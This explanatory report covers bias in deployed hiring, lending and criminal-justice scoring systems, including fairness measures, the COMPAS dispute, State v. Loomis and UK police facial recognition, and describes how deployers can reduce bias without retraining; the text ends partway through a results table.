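# Bias in deployed hiring, lending and criminal justice systems, and how it is reduced after release

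## How automated decisions are made, and what can be changed after release

Employers, lenders, police forces and courts use software to help decide who gets an interview, who gets a loan and whom the justice system watches more closely. Most of these programs score each person on how likely they are to do something in future, such as stay in a job, repay a debt or commit another offence. Lenders have worked this way for decades. In hiring, the practice is newer and growing fast, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US law on job discrimination.

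Such a system is biased, in the everyday sense, when its scores or decisions systematically disadvantage one group of people relative to another without good reason. Statisticians and lawyers have defined bias more precisely in several ways, and the same system can be biased under one definition and unbiased under another.

Organisations often find bias only once a system is in use. The standard remedy is to retrain the model, fitting it again on new or altered data. This requires access to the model, the data and the training process, and the organisation using the model may have none of them. It can then change only the parts of the decision process that it controls.

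### From an application to a decision

An invented call centre has 1,000 applicants for a large intake. Its software starts from features, the recorded facts about each applicant: years of experience, a typing test result, gaps in employment, and the distance from home to the office. A model fitted to the records of past employees combines these features into a score. To keep the arithmetic short, the only possible scores in this example are 2, 4 and 8 out of 10. An 8 should mean that the applicant, if hired, has an 80% chance of still being in the job and meeting its targets a year later.

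The call centre then picks a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. It picks 5, so applicants with an 8 go on to interview and everyone else gets a rejection email. Finally, a recruiter reads the shortlist and can remove people from it or add them.

Race is not among the features, but excluding it does little to prevent unequal treatment. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, distance from the office is a proxy for race. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls it naive to expect that deleting the protected attribute will produce equal treatment, because proxies encode it indirectly.

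### The same shortlist under several measures

Suppose that 600 of the applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and that the call centre knows which of them would have succeeded in the job, although no real employer could know this.

| Score | Group A applicants | Of whom would succeed | Group B applicants | Of whom would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (interview) | 270 | 216 | 120 | 96 |
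| 4 (reject) | 90 | 36 | 40 | 16 |
| 2 (reject) | 240 | 48 | 240 | 48 |
| All | 600 | 300 | 400 | 160 |

The usual fairness measures all come from these counts.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group that would succeed | 300/600 = 50% | 160/400 = 40% |
| Selection rate: share of the group that gets an interview | 270/600 = 45% | 120/400 = 30% |
| True positive rate: share interviewed among those who would succeed | 216/300 = 72% | 96/160 = 60% |
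| False positive rate: share interviewed among those who would not succeed | 54/300 = 18% | 24/240 = 10% |
| Calibration at score 8: share who would succeed among those with an 8 | 216/270 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |

Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive decisions at the same rate. The call centre misses it by 15 percentage points. US employment guidelines contain a looser test, the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The call centre fails this test because group B's rate of 30% is only 67% of group A's rate of 45%. Passing would not have ruled out adverse impact, since smaller differences may also count where they are significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

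Researchers now also apply the 80% line to loans and court scores, but only by convention. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US statute on lending discrimination, does not adopt it. The ratio is also flawed because a lender could bring it close to 100% by refusing nearly everybody.

Selection rates don't show whether the right people were selected. Equalized odds accounts for this by requiring every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Here, the groups differ on both. An applicant who would do the job well has a 40% chance of rejection in group B and a 28% chance in group A. Some studies combine the two gaps, 12 points in the true positive rate and 8 in the false positive rate, into one number. *BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025)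 averages them, which would give 10 points. Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit, reports the larger gap by default, which is 12. Two published figures for "equalized odds difference" may therefore not be comparable.

The tool satisfies the last measure in the table, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. In each group, 80% of the people who score 8 would succeed, and the success rates for scores of 4 and 2 also match. The call centre could defend the tool by citing calibration, and a rejected applicant could attack it by citing unequal error rates, and both would be using correct figures. A better model would not necessarily settle the argument, because a calibrated score cannot in general also give equal error rates when base rates differ between groups. This result is best known from the dispute over COMPAS, a risk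 score that American courts use.

Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on the field. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, and the person harmed is the capable candidate whom the system misses. In criminal justice, a positive decision flags someone as likely to reoffend, so a false positive may mean detention or closer supervision for someone who would not have reoffended. Many lending models predict default, so a positive there also counts against the applicant. Narla notes that a ratio above 100% is then the warning sign.

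All of these figures become unreliable when a group is small. In a group of five applicants, one more interview raises the selection rate by 20 percentage points. Narla's test set of 1,235 COMPAS records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's equalized odds difference was 1.000, the maximum, with those two groups included and 0.296 without them. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size, arguing that comparing a single figure with a fixed cut-off flags noise in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

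### Why hiring, lending and criminal justice

Hiring, lending and criminal justice systems attract more lawsuits and legislation than much other software that treats people unevenly, partly because a wrong decision can deprive someone of a livelihood, a home or business, or their freedom. Another reason is that a single model can make the same mistake at every company that uses it, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants they review. Someone with an unusual work history can therefore be rejected repeatedly for the same reason.

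Automated decisions are difficult to appeal. A rejected applicant usually learns the outcome but not the score, the threshold or how other people fared, and cannot detect a pattern across groups from a single case. The organisation may not be able to help either. Burrows writes that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

The fourth reason is less obvious and does more to keep bias hidden: the organisation sees outcomes only for the people it selected. Even if the call centre hired everyone on its shortlist, it would see only how 390 people with a score of 8 performed, and would find that 80% of them succeeded in both groups. It would learn nothing about the 610 people it rejected, of whom 148 would have done well. The evidence it routinely collects would therefore make the tool look fair, because it could confirm that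 the tool was calibrated at the top score but could not compute a true or false positive rate.

Lenders are in the same position with the applicants they refuse, and courts with the defendants they detain. Courts also can observe only rearrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on who offends. A model trained on records like these can repeat past exclusions. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that maximises overall profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect historical redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

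### Vendors, deployers and the obstacles to retraining

A vendor is a company that builds a model and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model to make or inform decisions about people, whether or not it built the model. Some large lenders are both. The call centre is only a deployer. It chose the threshold and employs the recruiter, but the vendor chose the features, the records the model learned from and the outcome to predict.

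A deployer in that position may be unable to retrain for any of several reasons, and they often come together.

- **The model is hosted or closed.** The deployer sends in a record and gets back a score. Narla describes vendors that retrain on their own schedule, and interfaces that return predictions with no view of how the model was built. Cohen-Inger and colleagues likewise consider changes to the data or the training procedure often impractical or impossible where the model is hosted software or closed-source.
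- **The deployer has no training data.** The records may belong to the vendor or to the vendor's other customers. The deployer's own records cover only the people it selected, and may be too few.
- **The instrument is fixed and validated.** Some tools, especially in criminal justice and employment testing, have fixed weights and a study behind them showing that the scores predict what they should. New weights make a new instrument, and the old study no longer clearly covers it.
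- **Procurement is slow.** A public body may have a contract that runs for years and no clause in it about fairness repairs, so that even a willing vendor needs a new agreement first.
- **Retraining costs too much.** It takes specialists, computing time and fresh testing, and for a small deployer the bill may exceed the value of the tool.

Validation is a substantial obstacle to changing a hiring model. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which contain the four-fifths rule, set out how employers can show that a test with an adverse impact is related to the job. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with work behaviour. An employer that has paid for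 one such study has a strong motive not to change the model.

### How bias appears after release

A model that passes every check at launch can become biased later, even if nobody changes it. One cause is a change in the population it is used on. Narla describes a credit model that passes its fairness audit, after which the lender begins to serve a different regional mix of applicants. Overall accuracy, which the business dashboard tracks, holds steady, but the gap in approval rates grows large enough that it would have blocked the launch. The lender gets no alert because nobody is measuring the gap. Some products do monitor for bias, such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which recomputes bias measures on scheduled batches of live data and sends an alert when they leave an allowed range, but a deployer has to know that it needs one.

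A change in how a tool is used can have the same effect. Suppose the call centre starts hiring for a home-working version of the job and keeps the old tool. Living far from the office no longer predicts that people will leave, but the model still marks down distant applicants, most of whom are in group B. Of the 240 people in group B with a score of 2, perhaps 128 would now succeed, up from 48. Group B's true positive rate drops from 60% to 40%, because the tool still finds 96 capable people but there are now 240 to find instead of 160. A score of 2 now means a 53% chance of success in group B and, if nothing has changed for group A, still 20% there. The selection rates have not changed, so an employer that watched only the four-fifths ratio would see the same 67% as before.

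Software errors can also cause bias. For instance, a vendor's update might misread the date format on foreign certificates, so that applicants who trained abroad appear to have no qualifications. Such an error can affect a group as much as any skewed training set. The remedy is to find and correct the fault, and no fairness adjustment is needed once the records are right. It is worth ruling out an error before trying a statistical correction, which might hide the fault without removing it.

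### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and a repair for one can amount to the other.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer holds women to a higher threshold than men. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids it.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group and the rule is not justified by need. The EEOC's *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* applies this idea to automated hiring tools: a neutral selection procedure that disproportionately excludes people based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin is unlawful unless it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."

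The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, which disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it. Congress added the test for disparate impact to the statute in 1991. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and necessary to the business. If the employer shows this, the complainant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative is another model or rule that serves the same purpose with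 a smaller gap between groups.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, told the EEOC that its version of this test was unconstitutional. The office argued that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Under the opinion, disparate impact would serve only to detect probable intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and a complainant would have to prove that the proposed alternative works equally well, taking cost into account. The opinion expressly excludes disparate impact claims about age, which rest on a different statute.

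This is a large change in what the federal government says it will pursue, but it changes less about what deployers can be sued for. The opinion does not amend Title VII or eliminate claims by private parties or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel wrote the opinion, but the EEOC has since moved to withdraw its part in them. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the agency had not yet issued the rule. The federal Office of Personnel Management has already removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, which has limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines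 References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing with the EEOC, the agency that used it most, but private plaintiffs can still use the calculation to show a court that a gap exists.

### Where a deployer can still act

A deployer that cannot retrain still has up to six places to intervene, depending on what its contract and its technical access allow.

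| Point of intervention | What the deployer does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Corrects, masks or removes features before the model receives them | Control over the data it sends |
| Internal activations | Alters the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and output | Open weights (the numbers that training fixed) and its own machines to run them on |
| Scores | Adjusts each finished score before anyone uses it | Raw scores, not just a yes or no |
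| Thresholds | Moves the cut-off, for everyone or by group | Control of the setting |
| Human review | Has staff check decisions and overturn some | Time, training and authority to disagree |
| Withdrawal | Stops using the system | Another way to decide |

Changes to scores and thresholds go by the name of post-processing: they alter a finished model's scores or decisions without altering the model.

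Changing the inputs takes little effort where it works. The call centre could stop sending the distance to the office, provided that the hosted model accepts a blank and handles it sensibly. Cohen-Inger and colleagues use a more elaborate method. They query the model again with the protected attribute reversed and, if the answer changes, average in extra predictions. This requires the deployer to hold the protected attribute, which many do not collect.

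The trade-offs of a repair are clearest when the threshold changes. If the call centre lowers its threshold from 5 to 3 for everybody, it interviews 60% of group A and 40% of group B, but the ratio between their selection rates stays at 67%. If it lowers the threshold for group B alone, group B's selection rate rises to 40% against group A's 45%, a ratio of 89%, which passes the four-fifths test. The error rates also become nearly equal, with true positive rates of 70% and 72% and false positive rates of 20% and 18%. This is a good trade-off for a fairness repair, though it requires 40 more interviews, 24 of them with people who would not succeed, and lowers the success rate among group B's interviewees from 80% to 70%.

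It is also the repair most exposed to a charge of disparate treatment, because two applicants with the same score of 4 get different answers depending on their group. An employer can face the same charge for discarding results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim. A change that applies the same rule to everyone, such as dropping a feature that does not predict performance, is easier to defend legally. How much of the gap such a change can close varies by model.

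The value of human review depends heavily on which cases the reviewer sees. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist never sees the 64 people in group B who would have succeeded but scored too low. A recruiter who also reviewed a random sample of the rejected applications would see some of them. Hiring a few people from that sample would give the call centre its first evidence of how rejected applicants perform, although most of those hires would probably fail.

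Withdrawing a tool requires no technical access, although a contract may make it expensive. Withdrawal ends any bias the tool was adding, and the organisation returns to the method the tool replaced. In the call centre's case, that means recruiters skimming 1,000 applications, with error rates that nobody has measured.

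## COMPAS risk scores in American courts

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that scores people in the criminal justice system on how likely they are to commit another crime. Its vendor is Northpointe, now called equivant. In 2016 journalists reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants, and the company replied that they were equally predictive for both races. Both sides' calculations were correct, but they used different measures of fairness. Researchers soon proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both measures when reoffending rates differ between groups.

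### What the score predicts and what a judge sees

According to the news organisation ProPublica, the scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the inputs. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes education and employment, but would not disclose the calculations.

COMPAS has 22 scales. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) lists the risk of recidivism and the risk of violent recidivism as the most widely used. Northpointe's practitioner guide defines recidivism as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Each score ranks a person against a comparison population, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending.

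In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, a COMPAS report may be attached to the presentence investigation, the background report on an offender that judges read before sentencing. In both places, judges see the numbers and labels but not how they were calculated. Courts therefore use a model they cannot retrain, but they decide what a given score leads to.

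### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with later arrests. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They calculated error rates for 7,214 of these people, treating any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

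| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Share scored medium or high | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate: share scored medium or high among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share scored low among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
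| Share with a new arrest among those scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to receive a medium or high COMPAS score. The tool underestimated risk more often for white defendants, scoring nearly half of those who reoffended as low risk.

Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72.

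ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a larger problem. Among people with less than two years of follow-up, the reporters had removed those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. The extra reoffenders inflate the base rates in the table and the shares in its last row. They don't affect the false positive rates, the finding that drew most attention, because those rates count only people with no new arrest.

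### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's researchers answered that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. They checked whether flagged defendants were equally likely to reoffend regardless of race, a property called predictive parity. The figures in the last row of ProPublica's table, 63% and 59%, come close to parity. Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity if the court flags defendants who score above 4 or any higher cut-off.

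The scores are also roughly calibrated by race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among Broward defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

This matters to a judge, who uses the score to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If a 7 meant different things for different races, the judge would have a reason to read it differently for each. A defendant who is not going to reoffend worries instead about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being flagged anyway.

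Calibration is also weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detain some Black ones, in a place where 20% of each group reoffends. The official uses the available information to rate Black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but ignores it for white defendants and rates them all at 20%. With a threshold of 30% for everybody, the official detains only the Black defendants rated at 40%, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. The researchers saw no evidence that any vendor had done this on purpose, but carelessness could have a similar effect, and an outsider with only scores and outcomes could not detect it. They recommend inspecting the algorithm, which Northpointe's secrecy prevents.

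### Why the error rates could not match

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's once the base rates differ. The proof uses each group's base rate (p), its false positive rate (FPR) and two other quantities:

- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. It equals one minus the true positive rate.

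In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. Among flagged people, true and false positives stand in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so the number of false positives is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups. The product of the last two factors is 0.667 × 0.65, or 0.433, in both. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1 and the false positive rate is about 43%. In a group with a base rate of 0.4, the first factor is 0.667 and the false positive rate is about 29%. The people the tool flags are equally likely to reoffend in either group, and it flags the same share of reoffenders in each, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the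 base rates.

Closing that gap would make another measure worse. Chouldechova estimates that lowering the Black false positive rate in Broward to the white rate, while holding PPV at the white level, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. Unless the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, its scores cannot meet all three of these conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups.

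A few lines of algebra show why. Suppose each score is a probability, and that in both groups reoffenders average x and non-reoffenders average y. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score must equal its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation with the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but such a tool couldn't tell people apart.

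Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can roughly meet the three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Neither was true in Broward County. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, so a judge who estimated risks without software would face the same conflict.

### What a court can do with a fixed score

The identity rules out one outcome, equal error rates together with equal predictive value, but a court still has choices to make.

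Broward could raise the threshold for everyone by treating only scores of 8 or more as grounds for detention. It would then wrongly detain fewer people of every race, but release more people who go on to reoffend. The relative gap between Black and white defendants would also widen. When ProPublica used this stricter definition, Black non-reoffenders were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, up from about twice.

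A court could set separate thresholds, for instance by detaining white defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants who score above 6. Hardt, Price and Srebro published an algorithm in 2016 that finds thresholds that satisfy equalized odds. Chouldechova thinks separate thresholds may be the best approach in some cases, because allowing modest differences in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible. But the court would then treat two people with the same score differently because of race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Hiring and credit have their own rules on separate thresholds.

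COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Adopting it would have been one of the less contentious repairs, and would have required a change of settings or contract but no retraining by the county.

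A court can also change what a high score leads to. Chouldechova gives a formula for the harm when the score alone determines whether a defendant gets the longer or the shorter of two sentences. Among people who would not reoffend, the average gap between groups equals the difference between the two sentences times the difference between the groups' false positive rates. With Broward's error rates and a choice between 12 months and none, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. If the choice were between supervision in the community and no supervision, the same errors would do much less harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest using supervision in this way for pretrial defendants, and mention a Virginia experiment in which randomly chosen agencies adopted supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were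 nearly twice as likely to be released.

### The public-safety cost of separate thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure the downside of equalising outcomes between races, using 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. To predict arrests for violent crime within two years, they fitted their own model instead of using the COMPAS scores. Their model excluded race and ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did.

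Each rule compared detains 30% of defendants. The rule that prevents the most violent crime applies the same risk threshold to everyone and detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who would not go on to commit a violent offence, it detains 32% of those who are Black and 14% of those who are white. The other rules narrow one of these gaps by using different thresholds for different racial groups.

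| Rule | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would have released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The added risk arises because, with the number of jail places fixed, equalising the figures means detaining some lower-risk white defendants and releasing the same number of higher-risk Black defendants. A county willing to detain fewer people could raise the threshold for Black defendants only. The county would then jail no one just to even up the figures, although the releases would still carry some risk. The percentages also depend on one county's data and on a detention rate that the researchers chose to match the share of defendants whom COMPAS rated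 medium or high risk.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that estimates like these are too high because they count arrests instead of crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests overstates the risk Black defendants pose. Correcting the scores in their favour would then bring predictions closer to actual offending, and some or all of the estimated cost would disappear.

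The argument is sound within its limits, but the accompanying experiment doesn't measure the trade-off. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai fitted a standard model to the Broward data, then a series of models constrained towards demographic parity. In their tables a "positive" result is a low-risk rating, so a "false positive" is someone rated low risk who is then rearrested. These false positives rose from 107 to 250 among Black defendants and from 124 to 171 among everyone else. But the parity model comes close to equality by rating about 98% of all defendants low risk, so the result is of little use for a court that detains 30% of defendants and must choose which ones. Their equalized-odds model also mixes the effects of fairness and leniency, since it cuts the share rated high risk from about 35% to about 18%.

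The theoretical claim remains, but it is conditional. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness constraint could overcorrect, and they say it avoids reducing safety only if the correction is no bigger than the bias in arrests.

### Rearrest measures policing as well as offending

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, half of the people with a certain record reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second, so the rearrest rates are 30% and 20%. A tool that predicts rearrest would score the two groups at 30% and 20%, and it would appear perfectly calibrated in an audit that used rearrest data. A court with a detention threshold of 25% would detain everyone in the first group and no one in the second, though their real risk of reoffending is the same. In this example, separate thresholds for the two groups would correct the error without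 reducing safety.

How closely Broward resembles this depends on the crime, and the case for a resemblance is strong for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people account for an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users and 29% of drug arrests. The general COMPAS recidivism score counts any new misdemeanour or felony, so it directly reflects this kind of difference.

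Bias is harder to judge in arrests for violent crime, and the two sides disagree about it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose violent arrests as their outcome partly because police have less discretion over serious crime. They cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched both victims' reports and offenders' own reports. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the gap between Black and white people is larger in violent arrests than in convictions, and that studies controlling for neighbourhood conditions and policing do not find more violent offending by Black people. Their clearest evidence is about drug arrests, so it doesn't bear on an estimate based on violent ones. The 7% and 9% figures are probably too high if there is any bias in violent arrests, but nobody has shown that the true figures are zero.

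The same objection weakens ProPublica's figures. Chouldechova points out that in 2015 police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught. If the chance of being caught differs by race, both the measured gap in false positive rates and the calibration Northpointe relied on are off by an unknown amount.

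A court concerned about police discretion could give more weight to the violence scale, whose outcome is less exposed to it, but the scale's predictions are less reliable. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so, compared with 61% for reoffending of any kind. On this scale too, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated at higher risk.

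### State v. Loomis

The leading court decision on COMPAS concerns sentencing in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in La Crosse County, and the judge could also consider more serious charges that prosecutors had dropped. According to midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the presentence report included high COMPAS scores, and the judge mentioned them among other factors in refusing probation. Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He argued in part that nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS could check how it had calculated them.

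The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), ruled against Loomis. It held that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must now carry written warnings:

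- The company treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or works out the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
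- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The ruling cited the analysis that ProPublica had published less than two months earlier, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, from the COMPAS vendor equivant, presents the decision as confirmation that the state can keep using COMPAS to aid judges.

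The warnings are easy to add, but they leave every score and threshold unchanged, so any reduction in bias depends entirely on how judges respond to them. The warning about minority offenders gives no error rates, so a judge who takes it seriously still has to guess whether to discount a Black defendant's score and by how much. A judge who openly discounted the score for this reason would be treating defendants differently by race.

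Judges' discretion can also add bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) of a different risk tool, used in Virginia. It found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The same judges' sentences were almost 30% shorter for defendants under 23 than for older defendants at the same risk level, which suggests that judges override a score when they think it misses something.

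COMPAS is still on the market a decade after the dispute, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe it as widely used. They suggest that courts consider giving up such predictions altogether. Whether that would help depends on what judges do without the predictions. Chouldechova cites a large literature showing that statistical tools tend to predict better than professionals. COMPAS may be a poor example of that advantage, since Dressel and Farid (2018) found that it was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

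## Facial recognition searches of the UK Police National Database

The Police National Database (PND) is an intelligence system that police forces across the UK share. Since 2013 officers have been able to search it by face. They submit a picture of someone they cannot identify, and the software looks for similar faces among custody photographs. It wrongly suggests Black and Asian people, women and younger people more often than others. Forces cannot retrain the software, but police chiefs can change its threshold for suggesting a match. In 2024 they raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change the next month after forces complained about getting fewer leads.

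### How a search works

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describe the steps of a search:

1. An investigator obtains a still image of the unknown person, called the probe image. It might come from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media.
2. A trained operator submits the probe image, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs.
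3. The software gives each photograph a score for its similarity to the probe image.
4. The software drops every photograph that scores below a threshold and lists the best of the rest, closest match first. The people in these photographs are the candidates.
5. The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. If one looks right, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who checks it again and looks for other evidence.

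Several organisations share control of this process. The vendor, Cognitec, built the algorithm, the Home Office (the ministry responsible for policing) bought it, and police forces run about 25,000 searches a month. Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) says in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC).

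The people at risk of a false match are those whose photographs are already in the database, including some whom police arrested but never charged. In 2012 the High Court ruled it unlawful to keep custody images under the rules then in force, partly because police treated the information of convicted and unconvicted people alike. Forces were still keeping and using images of unconvicted people in 2023–24, according to Computer Weekly. Deleting these images would remove those people's risk of a false match without changing the algorithm.

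### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, to test the algorithm. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who came from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. Its reference database held about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

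The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the database held another photograph of the volunteer and 3,914 in which it did not. The first set gives the true positive rate, which is the share of searches that return the right person. The second gives the false positive rate, which is the share that return anyone, since any candidate returned is wrong.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the right person is not in the database. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

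| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
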